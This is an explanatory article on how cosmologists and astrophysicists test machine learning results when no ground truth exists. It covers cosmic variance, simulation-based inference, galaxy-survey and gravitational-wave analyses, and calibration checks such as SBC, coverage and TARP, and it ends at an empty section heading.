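# Trusting machine learning discoveries in sciences without experimental ground truth

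## Why a result about the universe cannot be checked like a laboratory result

Cosmology is the study of the universe as a whole: what it contains, how it began and how it has changed. Astrophysics covers the stars, galaxies and other objects within it. Researchers in both fields increasingly rely on machine learning, a family of computer methods that improve as they process more examples. The scientists who will use the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to study dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, already depend on it. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work and reports machine learning throughout, from estimating galaxy distances to classifying exploding stars. It concludes that these methods help precise cosmology only if their stated uncertainties are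 trustworthy and they remain reliable when the simulations or training examples differ from the real sky.

It is hard to establish whether a method meets that condition, because there is mostly no ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method under test. A company building software to read handwritten postcodes can get ground truth by asking people to read the same envelopes. Nobody can do the equivalent for the universe's amount of dark matter, the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its gravity.

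### One universe

A physicist in a laboratory can repeat an experiment, change one condition while holding the rest fixed, and often test the apparatus on a sample whose properties others have already measured. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, point out that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces 40 million proton collisions a second at precisely controlled energies, so physicists can compare the observed spread of outcomes with the spread that a theory predicts. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe. They cannot start a second one with a little more matter in it, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cosmology* (2017) stresses, they have nothing similar to compare it with.

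Much of astronomy falls between laboratory science and the study of the universe as a whole. Astronomers cannot control an exploding star, but they have recorded thousands of them and can look for regularities. Gravitational-wave detectors pick up the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. They record tens to hundreds of events a year, but the first discovery, in 2015, rested on a single event. Results are hardest to check when the object of study is the universe itself.

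The uncertainty that comes from having only one universe to observe has an exact size, which cosmologists call cosmic variance. The standard example is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, which has slightly warmer and cooler spots across the sky. Theory predicts how strong these variations should be, on average, at each angular scale, but not where a warm spot will fall. Cosmologists label the scales with a number ℓ, where ℓ = 2 stands for the broadest patterns and larger values for finer ones. At each ℓ there are 2ℓ + 1 independent patterns, or modes. The theory treats their strengths as random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance C_ℓ, which is the quantity cosmologists want to measure.

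An observer estimates C_ℓ by squaring the 2ℓ + 1 strengths and averaging them. For a bell curve, each square scatters around C_ℓ with a variance of 2C_ℓ². Averaging 2ℓ + 1 of them divides that variance by 2ℓ + 1, and taking the square root gives the relative uncertainty:

ΔC_ℓ / C_ℓ = √(2 / (2ℓ + 1))

At ℓ = 2 there are five modes, and the uncertainty is about 63%. It falls to 22% at ℓ = 20 and to about 3% at ℓ = 1000. This uncertainty does not depend on the telescope. The 1997 review *The Cosmic Microwave Background Anisotropy Experiments* reports that the COBE satellite's four-year map had already reached this limit for ℓ up to about 20. Observing only part of the sky increases the variance, which roughly doubles when half the sky is observed.

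In *The information content of cosmic microwave background anisotropies*, Scott, Contreras and colleagues (2016) distinguish facts about our particular sky from facts about the cosmological model. Astronomers can measure a given warm spot ever more precisely, but on the largest scales this tells them almost nothing more about the model, because the spot was one random outcome among many that the model allowed. A machine learning method that sharpens the map has the same limit. There may be a partial way around it. Observers in distant places would see different patches of the early universe, which would provide new samples, as *Getting Around Cosmic Variance* (1997) points out. Clusters of galaxies can stand in for some of those observers, because the gas in a cluster scatters the background radiation, and the polarization of the scattered radiation carries information about how the sky looks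 from there. Measuring many clusters would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

The one available sample is also biased, because some objects are more likely than others to enter the data. This distortion is called a selection effect. For example, faint galaxies drop out of a survey as distance increases, so the distant galaxies in its catalogue are brighter than distant galaxies in general. Software now adds its own selection effects. The Rubin Observatory expects to flag some 100,000 events of possible interest every night, far more than other telescopes can follow up, and classifiers will help choose among them. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, argue that observatories must preserve each version of such a classifier exactly, so that later researchers can run it on simulated events and find out what it tends to reject.

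Grosso and colleagues call data collection "largely irreversible" and add that a larger or more sophisticated network cannot restore information that the instrument failed to capture. If no telescope recorded the first hours of an explosion, astronomers cannot go back and observe them.

### Some vocabulary

A parameter is a number that a theory leaves open, such as the share of the universe's energy that takes the form of matter. A simulator is a program that produces artificial data for chosen values of the parameters. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the parameters had a given value. The prior is the probability that a researcher assigns to each value before looking at the data, and the posterior is the probability distribution after taking the data into account. Bayes' theorem connects them. With θ for the parameter and D for the data,

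p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

or in words, the posterior equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by a number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the matter share can only be 0.25 or 0.35, and an astronomer considers the two values equally likely, so each has a prior of one half. The astronomer runs a simulator 1,000 times at each value and counts how often it produces as many galaxy clusters as the real sky contains. This happens in 20 runs at 0.25 and in 60 runs at 0.35, so the likelihoods are 0.02 and 0.06. The posterior is then 25% for the lower value and 75% for the higher. If the simulator forms clusters too easily, the same calculation gives a wrong posterior without any sign of error.

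In simple problems researchers can write the likelihood as a formula, but in cosmology they usually cannot. Grosso and colleagues describe a long chain of random steps between a parameter and an observation: small irregularities in the early universe, the growth of structure under gravity, the behaviour of gas and stars, and finally the quirks of the instrument. The likelihood is a sum over every history that could have produced the same data, and no one can calculate it directly. Researchers can, however, run the chain forwards in a simulator. These fields must therefore rely on simulation, and most of the worry about machine learning in them concerns the quality of the simulators.

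Training data are the examples a machine learning method learns from. Most current methods use neural networks, which are programs with a great many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs match the examples. Developers set aside other examples, called held-out data, and use them only after training to check whether the network has learned something general or just memorized the training data.

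### What machine learning does in these sciences

Some networks find candidates by picking out likely planets from changes in their stars' brightness, sorting new explosions as they appear, and flagging objects that resemble nothing in the catalogue. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from nearly every branch of astronomy. Other networks compress data, turning a map with millions of pixels into a summary statistic, a small set of numbers that stands in for the map. Still others estimate parameters from simulated examples or reconstruct images from blurred or incomplete measurements.

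Networks called emulators can also replace slow simulations. An emulator learns to imitate a simulator in a small fraction of the computing time, which makes possible some analyses that no computer could otherwise finish. Hogg and Villar think emulators also introduce confirmation bias. They imagine two large cosmology experiments that both rely on emulators. One finds the values everybody expected, and the other finds something startling about the masses of neutrinos, very light particles that fill the universe. Repeating either analysis with the full simulator would be extremely expensive, and funders will be far more willing to pay to repeat the startling one, so an emulator error that happened to produce the expected answer would go undetected.

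Any analysis built on computationally demanding simulations arguably has this weakness. Hogg and Villar reply that an emulator widens the gap between the computation needed for the original analysis and for a check, because it reduces only the former, and that an emulator never does exactly what the simulator did. They see no simple remedy short of repeating every analysis. Choosing at random which results to repeat would at least stop the level of scrutiny from depending on what an experiment found, though each check would take as much computation as before.

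### Errors that weaken and errors that falsify

Grosso and colleagues separate errors that only weaken an analysis from errors that make its conclusion false. Jet taggers, which are used in collider physics, can illustrate both. A jet tagger is a classifier that recognizes which sprays of particles came from the process under study. If it catches 60% of them where a better one would catch 80%, physicists need about a third more collisions to collect the same number. This takes more time, but their eventual claim is still valid as long as they know the figure is 60% and allow for it.

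Suppose the tagger's success rate depends on how many collisions happen at once, and this dependence differs between the simulated training data and the real detector. The physicists would then correct for a 60% success rate when the true rate is different. More data would not help, because the estimate would only converge more closely on the wrong value.

A crude tool with a known success rate is safer than an excellent one whose success rate differs slightly from what its users believe. But knowing a success rate requires some form of ground truth. A network can also learn to exploit flaws that exist only in the simulation. It will then score well on held-out simulated data and fail on real observations of the sky, and the usual checks may not catch the problem.

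An error that is negligible in one use of a network's output can dominate in another. Hogg and Villar show this for networks that label large catalogues, for example by assigning a distance to each galaxy. Such a network pulls its estimates towards what was typical in its training data, which is sensible for a single uncertain galaxy. If each distance has a random error of 10% and a shared bias of 1%, the bias hardly matters for one galaxy. Averaging over 10,000 galaxies shrinks the random error to 0.1% but leaves the bias at 1%, so the bias dominates the result. This happens even when the training data represent the sky fairly and the network works as designed.

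### Why a good score is not enough

Developers of machine learning usually judge a model by its performance on held-out data. Hogg and Villar argue that the natural sciences apply a different and stricter standard. Scientists mostly want to know about things they cannot observe directly, such as the interior of the Sun or the distribution of dark matter, and they accept a theory when it explains several kinds of data and fits with other well-supported principles. Their best example is the expansion of the universe. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason's evidence for it mattered because it revealed something about the age and history of the cosmos, and few people would have cared if they had instead announced a network that predicted the motions of held-out galaxies just as accurately.

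Hogg and Villar's second example is shakier. They write that Ptolemy's Earth-centred model predicted planetary positions as well as Johannes Kepler's ellipses did, so something other than prediction must have decided between them. But the planetary tables Kepler published in 1627 were considerably more accurate than earlier ones, and this helped his case. Prediction counts for a good deal in science, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that prediction alone does not decide between theories. Hogg and Villar also allow that scientists might do well to move a little towards the machine learning view, since data outlast the theories that explain them.

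Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data. When that source is a simulator, a high score on held-out data shows that the network has learned the simulator, but not whether the simulator resembles the universe.

### Substitutes for ground truth

Scientists in these fields have found several partial replacements for the missing answers. The most common is to test an analysis on simulated data. Scientists choose the simulator's parameters, so they can check whether the analysis recovers them. The test is exact and easy to repeat, but it covers only the situations someone thought to simulate. Grosso and colleagues observe that nobody can fully validate a method on situations not yet seen, which is where new discoveries would be.

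Astronomers can check a candidate object through later observation. If a network proposes that a smudge is a rare kind of galaxy, they can look at it more closely with a better telescope, and it doesn't matter how the network reached the proposal. Hogg and Villar accept even an opaque method in such cases, as long as the follow-up test is well understood. This approach works much less well for a quantity like the matter content of the universe, which astronomers cannot single out for a closer look.

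Researchers can also add artificial signals to real data and count how many the analysis finds. The noise is then real, including oddities that a simulator might leave out, but the shape of the added signal still comes from a model.

Finally, cosmologists can check a result by measuring the same quantity in independent ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the density of ordinary matter. Cosmologists can infer it from the amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, that nuclear reactions made in the first few minutes after the Big Bang, or from the pattern of spots in the microwave background, which dates from several hundred thousand years later. The two methods rely on different physics and different instruments, and they agree on the density to about one percent. A single hidden mistake would be unlikely to produce that agreement. For the present expansion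 rate of the universe, however, the encyclopedia lists a discrepancy between values from nearby objects and values from the universe at large. Such a disagreement shows that there is an error in at least one of the analyses, or in the theory that connects them, but not where the error is.

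## Measuring physical quantities with networks trained on simulations

The calculation with two possible matter shares was easy because the astronomer compared only one number, the count of galaxy clusters. A real survey produces maps with millions of pixels, and no simulated map will match the observed one exactly. An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, requires only a close match. Researchers draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data for each, and keep the values whose data fall within some tolerance of the observation. A loose tolerance makes the answer less precise, but a tight one means discarding almost all the simulations. In a small demonstration in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026), only 30 of 2,000 simulations are kept.

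Simulation-based inference (SBI) means estimating parameters by learning from simulated data instead of using a written formula for the likelihood. Neural networks have made SBI practical for large datasets because they can learn from every simulation, including those that look little like the observation.

### From simulations to a posterior

The most direct version, neural posterior estimation, has five steps:

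1. Draw many parameter values from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once for each value, including the noise and gaps that the real instrument would produce.
3. Compress each simulated dataset into a summary statistic, using either a traditional measure or another network.
4. Train a network that takes the summary statistic as input and outputs a probability distribution over the parameters.
5. Compress the real observation in the same way and give it to the trained network.

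The first four steps take nearly all the computing time, and the fifth is fast enough that researchers can repeat it as often as they like. *Mitigating baryonic effects in weak lensing with higher-order statistics* (2026) uses this speed to compare survey areas and summary statistics in hundreds of separate inferences.

Training needs a score to minimize, called the loss. For posterior estimation it is

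L = −(1/N) Σ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of simulations, θᵢ is the parameter value used in simulation i, xᵢ is the resulting summary statistic, and q(θᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability density that the network assigns to θᵢ when its input is xᵢ. The loss is low when the network puts high probability on the values that really produced the data.

The network can learn to estimate posteriors even though its training data contain none. Each simulated dataset comes with a single parameter value, which is a random draw from the posterior for that dataset. Training on many datasets makes up for having only one draw from each.

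In the two-value example, 60 of the 80 runs that matched the real cluster count came from a matter share of 0.35 and 20 from 0.25. If the network assigns probability a to the higher value whenever it receives a match, its average loss over those runs is −(0.75 log a + 0.25 log(1 − a)), using natural logarithms. The loss is 0.69 when a is 0.5 and 0.79 when a is 0.95. It is lowest, at 0.56, when a is 0.75, which is the posterior that Bayes' theorem gave.

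The general argument takes one line of algebra. Write −log q as log(p/q) − log p, where p is the true posterior, and average over all the pairs that the prior and simulator can generate:

average loss = average over x of KL(p ‖ q) + a term that does not depend on q

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) when θ follows p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only when q equals the true posterior for every x that the simulator produces.

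That guarantee holds only with unlimited simulations, a sufficiently flexible network and successful training. With too few simulations, a network can memorize the single parameter value paired with each dataset, so its posteriors shrink towards points. The final loss cannot be used to tell how close the network's posteriors are to the true ones, because the size of the leftover term is usually unknown.

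The network must also be able to output distributions of many shapes. A common choice is a normalizing flow, which starts with a bell curve and applies a series of reversible stretches and bends. The network sets how strong each one is based on x.

### A hundred noisy measurements

A problem with an exact answer makes it clearer what the network has to learn. Suppose the prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). An instrument measures θ 100 times, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the measurements average 0.80. For bell curves, Bayes' theorem amounts to adding precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. The prior contributes 1 and so does each measurement, which makes 101 in total:

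posterior mean = (100 × 0.80 + 1 × 0) / 101 = 0.792

posterior standard deviation = 1/√101 = 0.0995

A researcher who had only the simulator would draw thousands of values of θ, simulate 100 measurements for each, and train a network on the results. To reproduce the exact answer, the network must weight all the measurements equally, because their average x̄ contains all the information in the data about θ. It must also multiply x̄ by 100/101, or 0.990, which pulls the estimate slightly towards the prior mean, and output a width of 0.0995 whatever the value of x̄.

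Minimizing the loss leads to these numbers. If the network outputs a bell curve with mean a × x̄ and standard deviation s, the average loss is, apart from a constant,

log s + (average of (θ − a × x̄)²) / (2s²)

The best a is the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit of θ against x̄. Across the simulations, x̄ has variance 1.01 and covariance 1 with θ, so the slope is 1/1.01 = 0.990. The residuals have variance 0.0099 and standard deviation 0.0995. Halving the correct width adds 0.81 to the average loss, compared with 0.32 for doubling it.

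The factor of 0.990 depends on how widely the researcher spread the training values. If those values had come from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, the same measurements would have given a posterior mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.071. The network's prior comes only from the training values, so the researcher sets the prior by choosing them.

Poor compression has a different effect, which is to widen the posterior. A compressor that kept only the first 25 measurements would produce a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.196, about twice as wide as necessary but correct for the information retained. Jeffrey, Whiteway and colleagues (2024) note in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* that poor compression by their own networks would reduce precision without introducing bias, because they compress the real and simulated data identically.

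### Learning the likelihood or a ratio instead

Neural likelihood estimation swaps the roles of data and parameters. The network learns q(x | θ), the distribution of the summary statistic for given parameters, by minimizing −Σ log q(xᵢ | θᵢ). The researcher then evaluates q at the observed summary, multiplies by the prior, and samples from the result with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that moves through parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its probability.

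This extra step makes each inference slower, but the training values no longer have to follow the prior. Jeffrey and colleagues note that researchers can therefore change the prior after running the simulations and run additional simulations where they would most improve the network. One drawback is that researchers must fix the compression beforehand, because any change to the summary statistic would change the distribution that the network is learning. In posterior estimation, they can train the compressor and the main network together.

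Neural ratio estimation uses a classifier. The researcher takes the simulated pairs of θ and x, makes a second set by shuffling them so that each x sits next to an unrelated θ, and trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. If f is the probability of "matched" that an ideal classifier would output, then

f / (1 − f) = p(x | θ) / p(x)

Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. In the two-value example, the simulator matched the cluster count in 6% of runs at 0.35 and in 4% of runs overall. The ratio is 1.5, and multiplying it by the prior of one half gives 75% again. Unlike flows, classifiers don't have to be reversible and can take almost any form. But they do badly when the data constrain the parameter tightly, because almost every shuffled pair is then an obvious mismatch and few of the training comparisons are informative.

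Rosso and Mayo (2025), in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, describe the choice between posterior, likelihood and ratio estimation largely as a trade-off between speed and freedom to change the prior. Posterior estimation suits a fixed prior and a stream of new observations that need quick answers. Likelihood and ratio estimation allow the prior to change, and they are also better at combining many independent observations, since likelihoods multiply. Someone who multiplied 100 single-measurement posteriors would count the prior 100 times and have to divide it out 99 times, which magnifies any small error in what the network learned.

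### Two galaxy surveys

SimBIG, a project that infers cosmological parameters from how galaxies cluster, uses posterior estimation. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator, which first computes how dark matter clumps under gravity for chosen values of five cosmological parameters. A second model, with nine other parameters, then places galaxies in the clumps, and a final stage imposes the boundaries and blind spots of the real survey. Pierre and colleagues trained their networks on 20,000 of the resulting artificial catalogues.

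One analysis from the project, *SimBIG* (2023), used patterns among triplets of galaxies in a tenth of the volume of BOSS, a survey of galaxy positions. It estimated the matter share, Ωm, at 0.293 ± 0.027 and σ8, which measures how clumpy matter is, at 0.783 with an uncertainty of about 0.04. A standard analysis would have needed roughly four times as many galaxies to match that precision on σ8.

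The Dark Energy Survey provides a larger example, which uses likelihood estimation. Its third-year data include the shapes of 100 million galaxies. Foreground matter bends the galaxies' light and distorts their shapes by about one percent, an effect known as weak lensing, so the distortions can be used to map that matter. Jeffrey and colleagues simulated 791 universes, varying seven cosmological parameters. They concentrated the simulations where earlier analyses suggested the answer would lie, so they chose to learn the likelihood.

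Williamson, Makinen and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, reanalysed the same data with the same simulations but better compression. Each simulated sky has room for four copies of the survey area. They ran each copy through a model of the survey four times, with new noise each time, which gave 12,656 mock surveys. They also varied the nuisance parameters, which are quantities of no interest in themselves that would bias the answer if held at a wrong value. These include errors in the galaxies' distances and the tendency of neighbouring galaxies to line up even without lensing. The final posterior therefore includes the uncertainty from these parameters.

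The map-level data contain about ten million numbers. One network compresses the power spectrum, which records how strongly the matter varies at each scale, to ten numbers. Other networks take three patches of the map as input and are trained to extract only information that the earlier summaries lack. After four rounds from different starting points, a last network reduces everything to seven numbers. Eight normalizing flows then learn how those seven numbers depend on the cosmological parameters, using mock surveys that were not used to train the compression.

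The table compares the results with those of a conventional analysis, which uses only correlations between pairs of points and an explicit likelihood formula. S8 is σ8 × √(Ωm/0.3), the combination that lensing measures best.

| Analysis of the third-year lensing data | S8 | Ωm |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.813 (+0.020, −0.029) | 0.303 (+0.040, −0.051) |
| Jeffrey and colleagues | 0.804 (+0.025, −0.017) | 0.283 (+0.020, −0.027) |
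| Williamson and colleagues | 0.808 ± 0.017 | 0.325 ± 0.024 |

Williamson and colleagues also estimated w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is −1 if dark energy is a cosmological constant. They allowed only values between −1 and −1/3 and found w below −0.766 with 68% probability. By their measure, their constraints on the three parameters together are almost three times as precise as those from the conventional analysis and 1.6 times as precise as those of Jeffrey and colleagues. After seeing the result, they discovered that a software bug had hidden some overconfidence. These figures include their correction, which moved the posteriors by less than 0.3 standard deviations.

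S8 barely changes between the three analyses. Ωm rose from 0.283 to 0.325 between the two simulation-based analyses, by more than either stated uncertainty, although both covered the same sky and used the same simulations. This is consistent with the argument that compression causes no bias, because two compressions can both be right on average and still respond differently to the noise in one dataset. But there is only one dataset, and a reader who saw only one of the Ωm values could not tell how much it depended on the choice of compression.

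### Checking a network against a known likelihood

Comparing these networks' posteriors with the exact ones would be the most direct check, but nobody can write down the full likelihood for a lensing map. Gravitational-wave astronomers can write their likelihood as a formula, because they can calculate the expected signal for any pair of merging black holes and have a good statistical description of the detector noise. They normally explore it with MCMC or a similar sampler, which is slow.

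DINGO, a program that applies neural posterior estimation to gravitational waves, typically produces a posterior in under a minute. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, use that posterior as a first proposal and then correct it with the formula. The technique is called importance sampling. The network proposes n sets of parameter values, and each set θᵢ receives a weight

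wᵢ = p(d | θᵢ) × p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | d)

where d is the observed data. Values that the network proposes too rarely get large weights, and values that it proposes too often get small ones. The weighted samples follow the exact posterior for the assumed likelihood and prior, even if the network's own posterior was somewhat off.

The weights also measure how good the proposal was. The sample efficiency is

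ε = (Σ wᵢ)² / (n × Σ wᵢ²)

A perfect network gives equal weights and an efficiency of 1. If one weight is much larger than all the others combined, ε falls to about 1/n. In the 100-measurement example, a network with the right mean but twice the right width would have an efficiency of 66%. A network with half the right width would do far worse, because a few proposals far from the centre would receive enormous weights, and ε would approach zero as n grew. The loss of efficiency also compounds across parameters. A merger has 15, and doubling the width of 15 independent parameters would leave an efficiency of 0.2%.

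By that standard DINGO does well. Dax, Green and colleagues analysed 42 black hole mergers using two different models of the signal, and the median efficiencies were 10.9% and 4.4%. Standard samplers are often about a hundred times less efficient. For GW150914, the first event detected, the efficiency was 28.8%. With 100,000 proposals per event, an efficiency of 4.4% is equivalent to 4,400 perfect samples. For another early event, GW151012, the network's posterior differed visibly from the MCMC result, and reweighting brought the two into almost perfect agreement. With the slower signal model, a standard sampler would have taken several months per event, compared with about ten hours for the network with reweighting.

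Other researchers have since used the method. *Evidence for eccentricity in the population of binary black holes* (2024) uses it to search for black holes on elongated orbits, which takes about a week of training and then about an hour per event. *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources* (2025) uses it with a larger compression network to compare designs for future detectors.

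A low efficiency is a warning, but it does not identify the cause. When Dax, Green and colleagues ran the method on a burst of instrumental noise with no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%. Data they had altered to mislead the network gave about 0.01%. Among the real events, GW200129 had efficiencies of 0.1% and 0.4% with the two signal models. Its data contain a noise burst, and the orbit may also wobble too strongly for either model to describe well. Efficiency also fell for a merger close to the edge of the mass range used in training. Dax, Heimel and Louppe add that a slight mismatch in how the parameters vary together can lower the efficiency even when the posterior for each parameter separately is accurate.

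High efficiency can also be misleading, because reweighting cannot restore a region that the network never samples. A network that missed one of two separate peaks could still have high efficiency if it matched the other well. The training loss makes this unlikely, because it grows without limit as the probability the network assigns to values that do occur approaches zero.

The likelihood can be wrong even when the efficiency is perfect, because the formula in the weights and the simulations used for training describe the same assumed process. Suppose the instrument in the 100-measurement example reads 0.3 too high and nobody has noticed. The true average is then 0.50, and the correct posterior mean is 0.495. A network trained without the offset would still output 0.792 ± 0.0995. A likelihood without the offset would match that output exactly, so all the weights would be equal and the efficiency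 would be 100%, even though the answer is three standard deviations from the correct one.

The noise burst produced a low efficiency only because the data were so unlike the training set that the network's output was poor. A fault that leaves the data resembling the training set does not lower the efficiency in this way. For the merger GW190731, the two signal models gave efficiencies of 32.6% and 31.0%. At most one model can be exactly right, and the efficiencies don't show which. The average weight is a little more useful because it estimates the probability of the data under each model, so the models can be ranked. For GW190731, the two probabilities are within about 2% of each other. Even a clear ranking would not expose an error that both models share, such as a wrong description of the detector noise.

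## Testing whether the stated uncertainties are right

Without a likelihood formula, cosmologists cannot correct a network's posterior the way gravitational-wave astronomers do. They can still test the trained network on simulated data it has not seen and compare its posterior with the known true values.

A single comparison proves very little. Suppose that a network in the 100-measurement example finds the right posterior mean but reports a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.0995. Its 95% intervals extend 0.098 to either side of the mean, slightly less than one correct standard deviation, so they contain the truth only 67.5% of the time. In a single trial, this network would pass about two times in three, while a perfect network would fail one time in twenty. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore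 test an algorithm on many true values, which they draw from the prior because it already defines which values are relevant.

### Ranking the truth among posterior draws

Their procedure, simulation-based calibration (SBC), works as follows:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with it.
3. Draw a fixed number of values, say 99, from the network's posterior for that dataset.
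4. Count how many of the 99 lie below the true value. This count is the rank, and it can be anything from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat for many datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is correct, all 100 ranks are equally likely. The true value is a random draw from the correct posterior, so it and the network's 99 values are 100 independent draws from the same distribution. If 1,000 datasets are sorted by rank into ten equally wide bins, each bin should hold about 100 datasets, and chance alone would rarely put fewer than 76 or more than 124 in a bin.

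The shape of the histogram indicates what is wrong. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow, so the truth often falls near or beyond the edge of the draws. The network that reports 0.05 would put about 260 of the 1,000 ranks in each end bin. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and a network that reported 0.2 would put fewer than ten ranks in each end bin. A slope means the estimates are biased. If they are too high, the truth tends to rank low and the counts pile up on the left.

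### Counting how often the intervals are right

Expected coverage is a more direct measure. The researcher again draws true values from the prior, simulates a dataset for each, and finds the smallest region that holds 95% of the network's posterior probability for that dataset. The actual coverage is the fraction of datasets whose region contains the true value. Repeating this for other percentages gives a curve of actual against stated coverage. The curve follows the diagonal if the network's posteriors are correct, falls below it if the network is overconfident, and lies above it if the posteriors are too wide, which statisticians call conservative.

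A network can pass this test without having learned anything. In the 100-measurement example, a network could ignore its input and always return the prior, N(0,1). Its 95% interval would always run from −1.96 to 1.96, and 95% of the true values would fall inside because they come from the same prior. The SBC histogram would also be flat, because the true values and the network's draws have the same distribution. Yet the network's posterior would be ten times too wide, and it would still return 0 ± 1 when the observed average was 0.80.

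One remedy is to measure how much the network has learned. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, recommend reporting the expected information gain alongside coverage:

gain = average of [log q(θ | x) − log p(θ)]

where q is the network's posterior, p is the prior and the average runs over simulated pairs. The gain is 0 for the network that returns the prior and 2.31 for the exact posterior. The overconfident network scores 1.52. Apart from its sign and a constant, this is the training loss, and its best achievable value is usually just as unknown.

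Changing the ranked quantity also lets SBC catch a posterior equal to the prior, which many statisticians had believed was impossible. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that this works if the quantity depends on the data as well as on the parameter. They favour ranking by the likelihood, which in the example amounts to ranking by closeness to the average measurement x̄. The truth usually lies within about 0.1 of x̄, so on average only about four of 99 draws from the prior would lie closer to x̄ than the truth does. With a correct posterior, about half of the draws would. Where there is no likelihood formula, researchers have to choose another quantity that depends on the data.

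### Many parameters at once

SBC normally produces one histogram per parameter, and can therefore miss errors in how parameters vary together. Finding the smallest 95% region requires the posterior's density, which some kinds of network cannot supply, and searching for the region becomes very expensive with many parameters. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, devised a test that needs only draws and distances, called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points):

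1. Draw true parameter values from the prior and simulate a dataset.
2. Draw many sets of parameter values from the network's posterior.
3. Pick a reference point at random in the parameter space.
4. Compute the fraction of the draws that lie closer to the reference point than the truth does.
5. Repeat for many datasets. If the posteriors are correct, every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

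When a posterior is too narrow, its draws cluster tightly, and the truth is often nearer to the reference point than all of them or farther from it than all of them. The fractions then bunch near 0 and 1.

TARP also detects some biases that ordinary coverage misses. Ordinary coverage depends only on the probability the network assigns to the truth, not on which side of the estimate the truth lies. Lemos and colleagues constructed artificial posteriors whose bias varied with the true value so that ordinary coverage looked perfect, and TARP detected the bias. They also tried the test on a blurred and distorted galaxy image with 256 unknown pixel values. With 500 simulations, it distinguished an exact method of sampling the posterior from a subtly biased one.

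Lemos and colleagues proved that if the fractions are right for every rule for placing the reference point, including rules that depend on the data, then the posterior is exact. In practice, a test tries only one or a few rules. In an example much like the 100-measurement one, a network that returned the prior passed TARP when the reference points did not depend on the data, but failed when they placed the points near the first measurement.

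### How often networks have failed

Hermans and colleagues carried out the first large survey of coverage in SBI, examining seven methods that included posterior, likelihood and ratio estimation and two forms of approximate Bayesian computation. They used seven test problems, ranging from a queue of customers to black hole mergers, and between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For methods that train one network for all observations, they measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. Other methods concentrate their simulations on a single observation and must be rerun for each new one, so they repeated the procedure for 300 observations. This took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for the methods that train a single network, and was not feasible for some combinations.

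Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, especially for the methods that focus on one observation, even though they were designed for that situation. Running many simulations did not always eliminate it. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, but not always enough to eliminate overconfidence.

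Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide, because wrongly excluding the true value sends research in the wrong direction, while failing to exclude a false one only delays it. Later work has tried to build in that preference. An ideal ratio classifier's average output on matched pairs and its average output on shuffled pairs add up to one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) penalizes a network during training when these two averages don't add up to one, and reports conservative posteriors on all its benchmarks. *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to posterior estimation. For simulators too slow to run often, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024)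 reduces overconfidence with Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of a network's adjustable numbers.

The problem has become less common but has not gone away. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) introduces a method whose posteriors pass SBC on most benchmarks after 30,000 simulations but are clearly overconfident on one where 92 of the data values are pure noise. Networks also need more simulations as the data become more informative. In *Benchmarking Exact, GP-Emulated, and Simulation-Based Inference for Late-Time Cosmology* (2026), 30,000 simulations were enough to match the exact answer to within 0.3 standard deviations for one combination of cosmic expansion measurements. With a supernova catalogue added, the results were still shifting at 30,000 simulations and settled only at 50,000 or more.

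### Right on average, wrong in our universe

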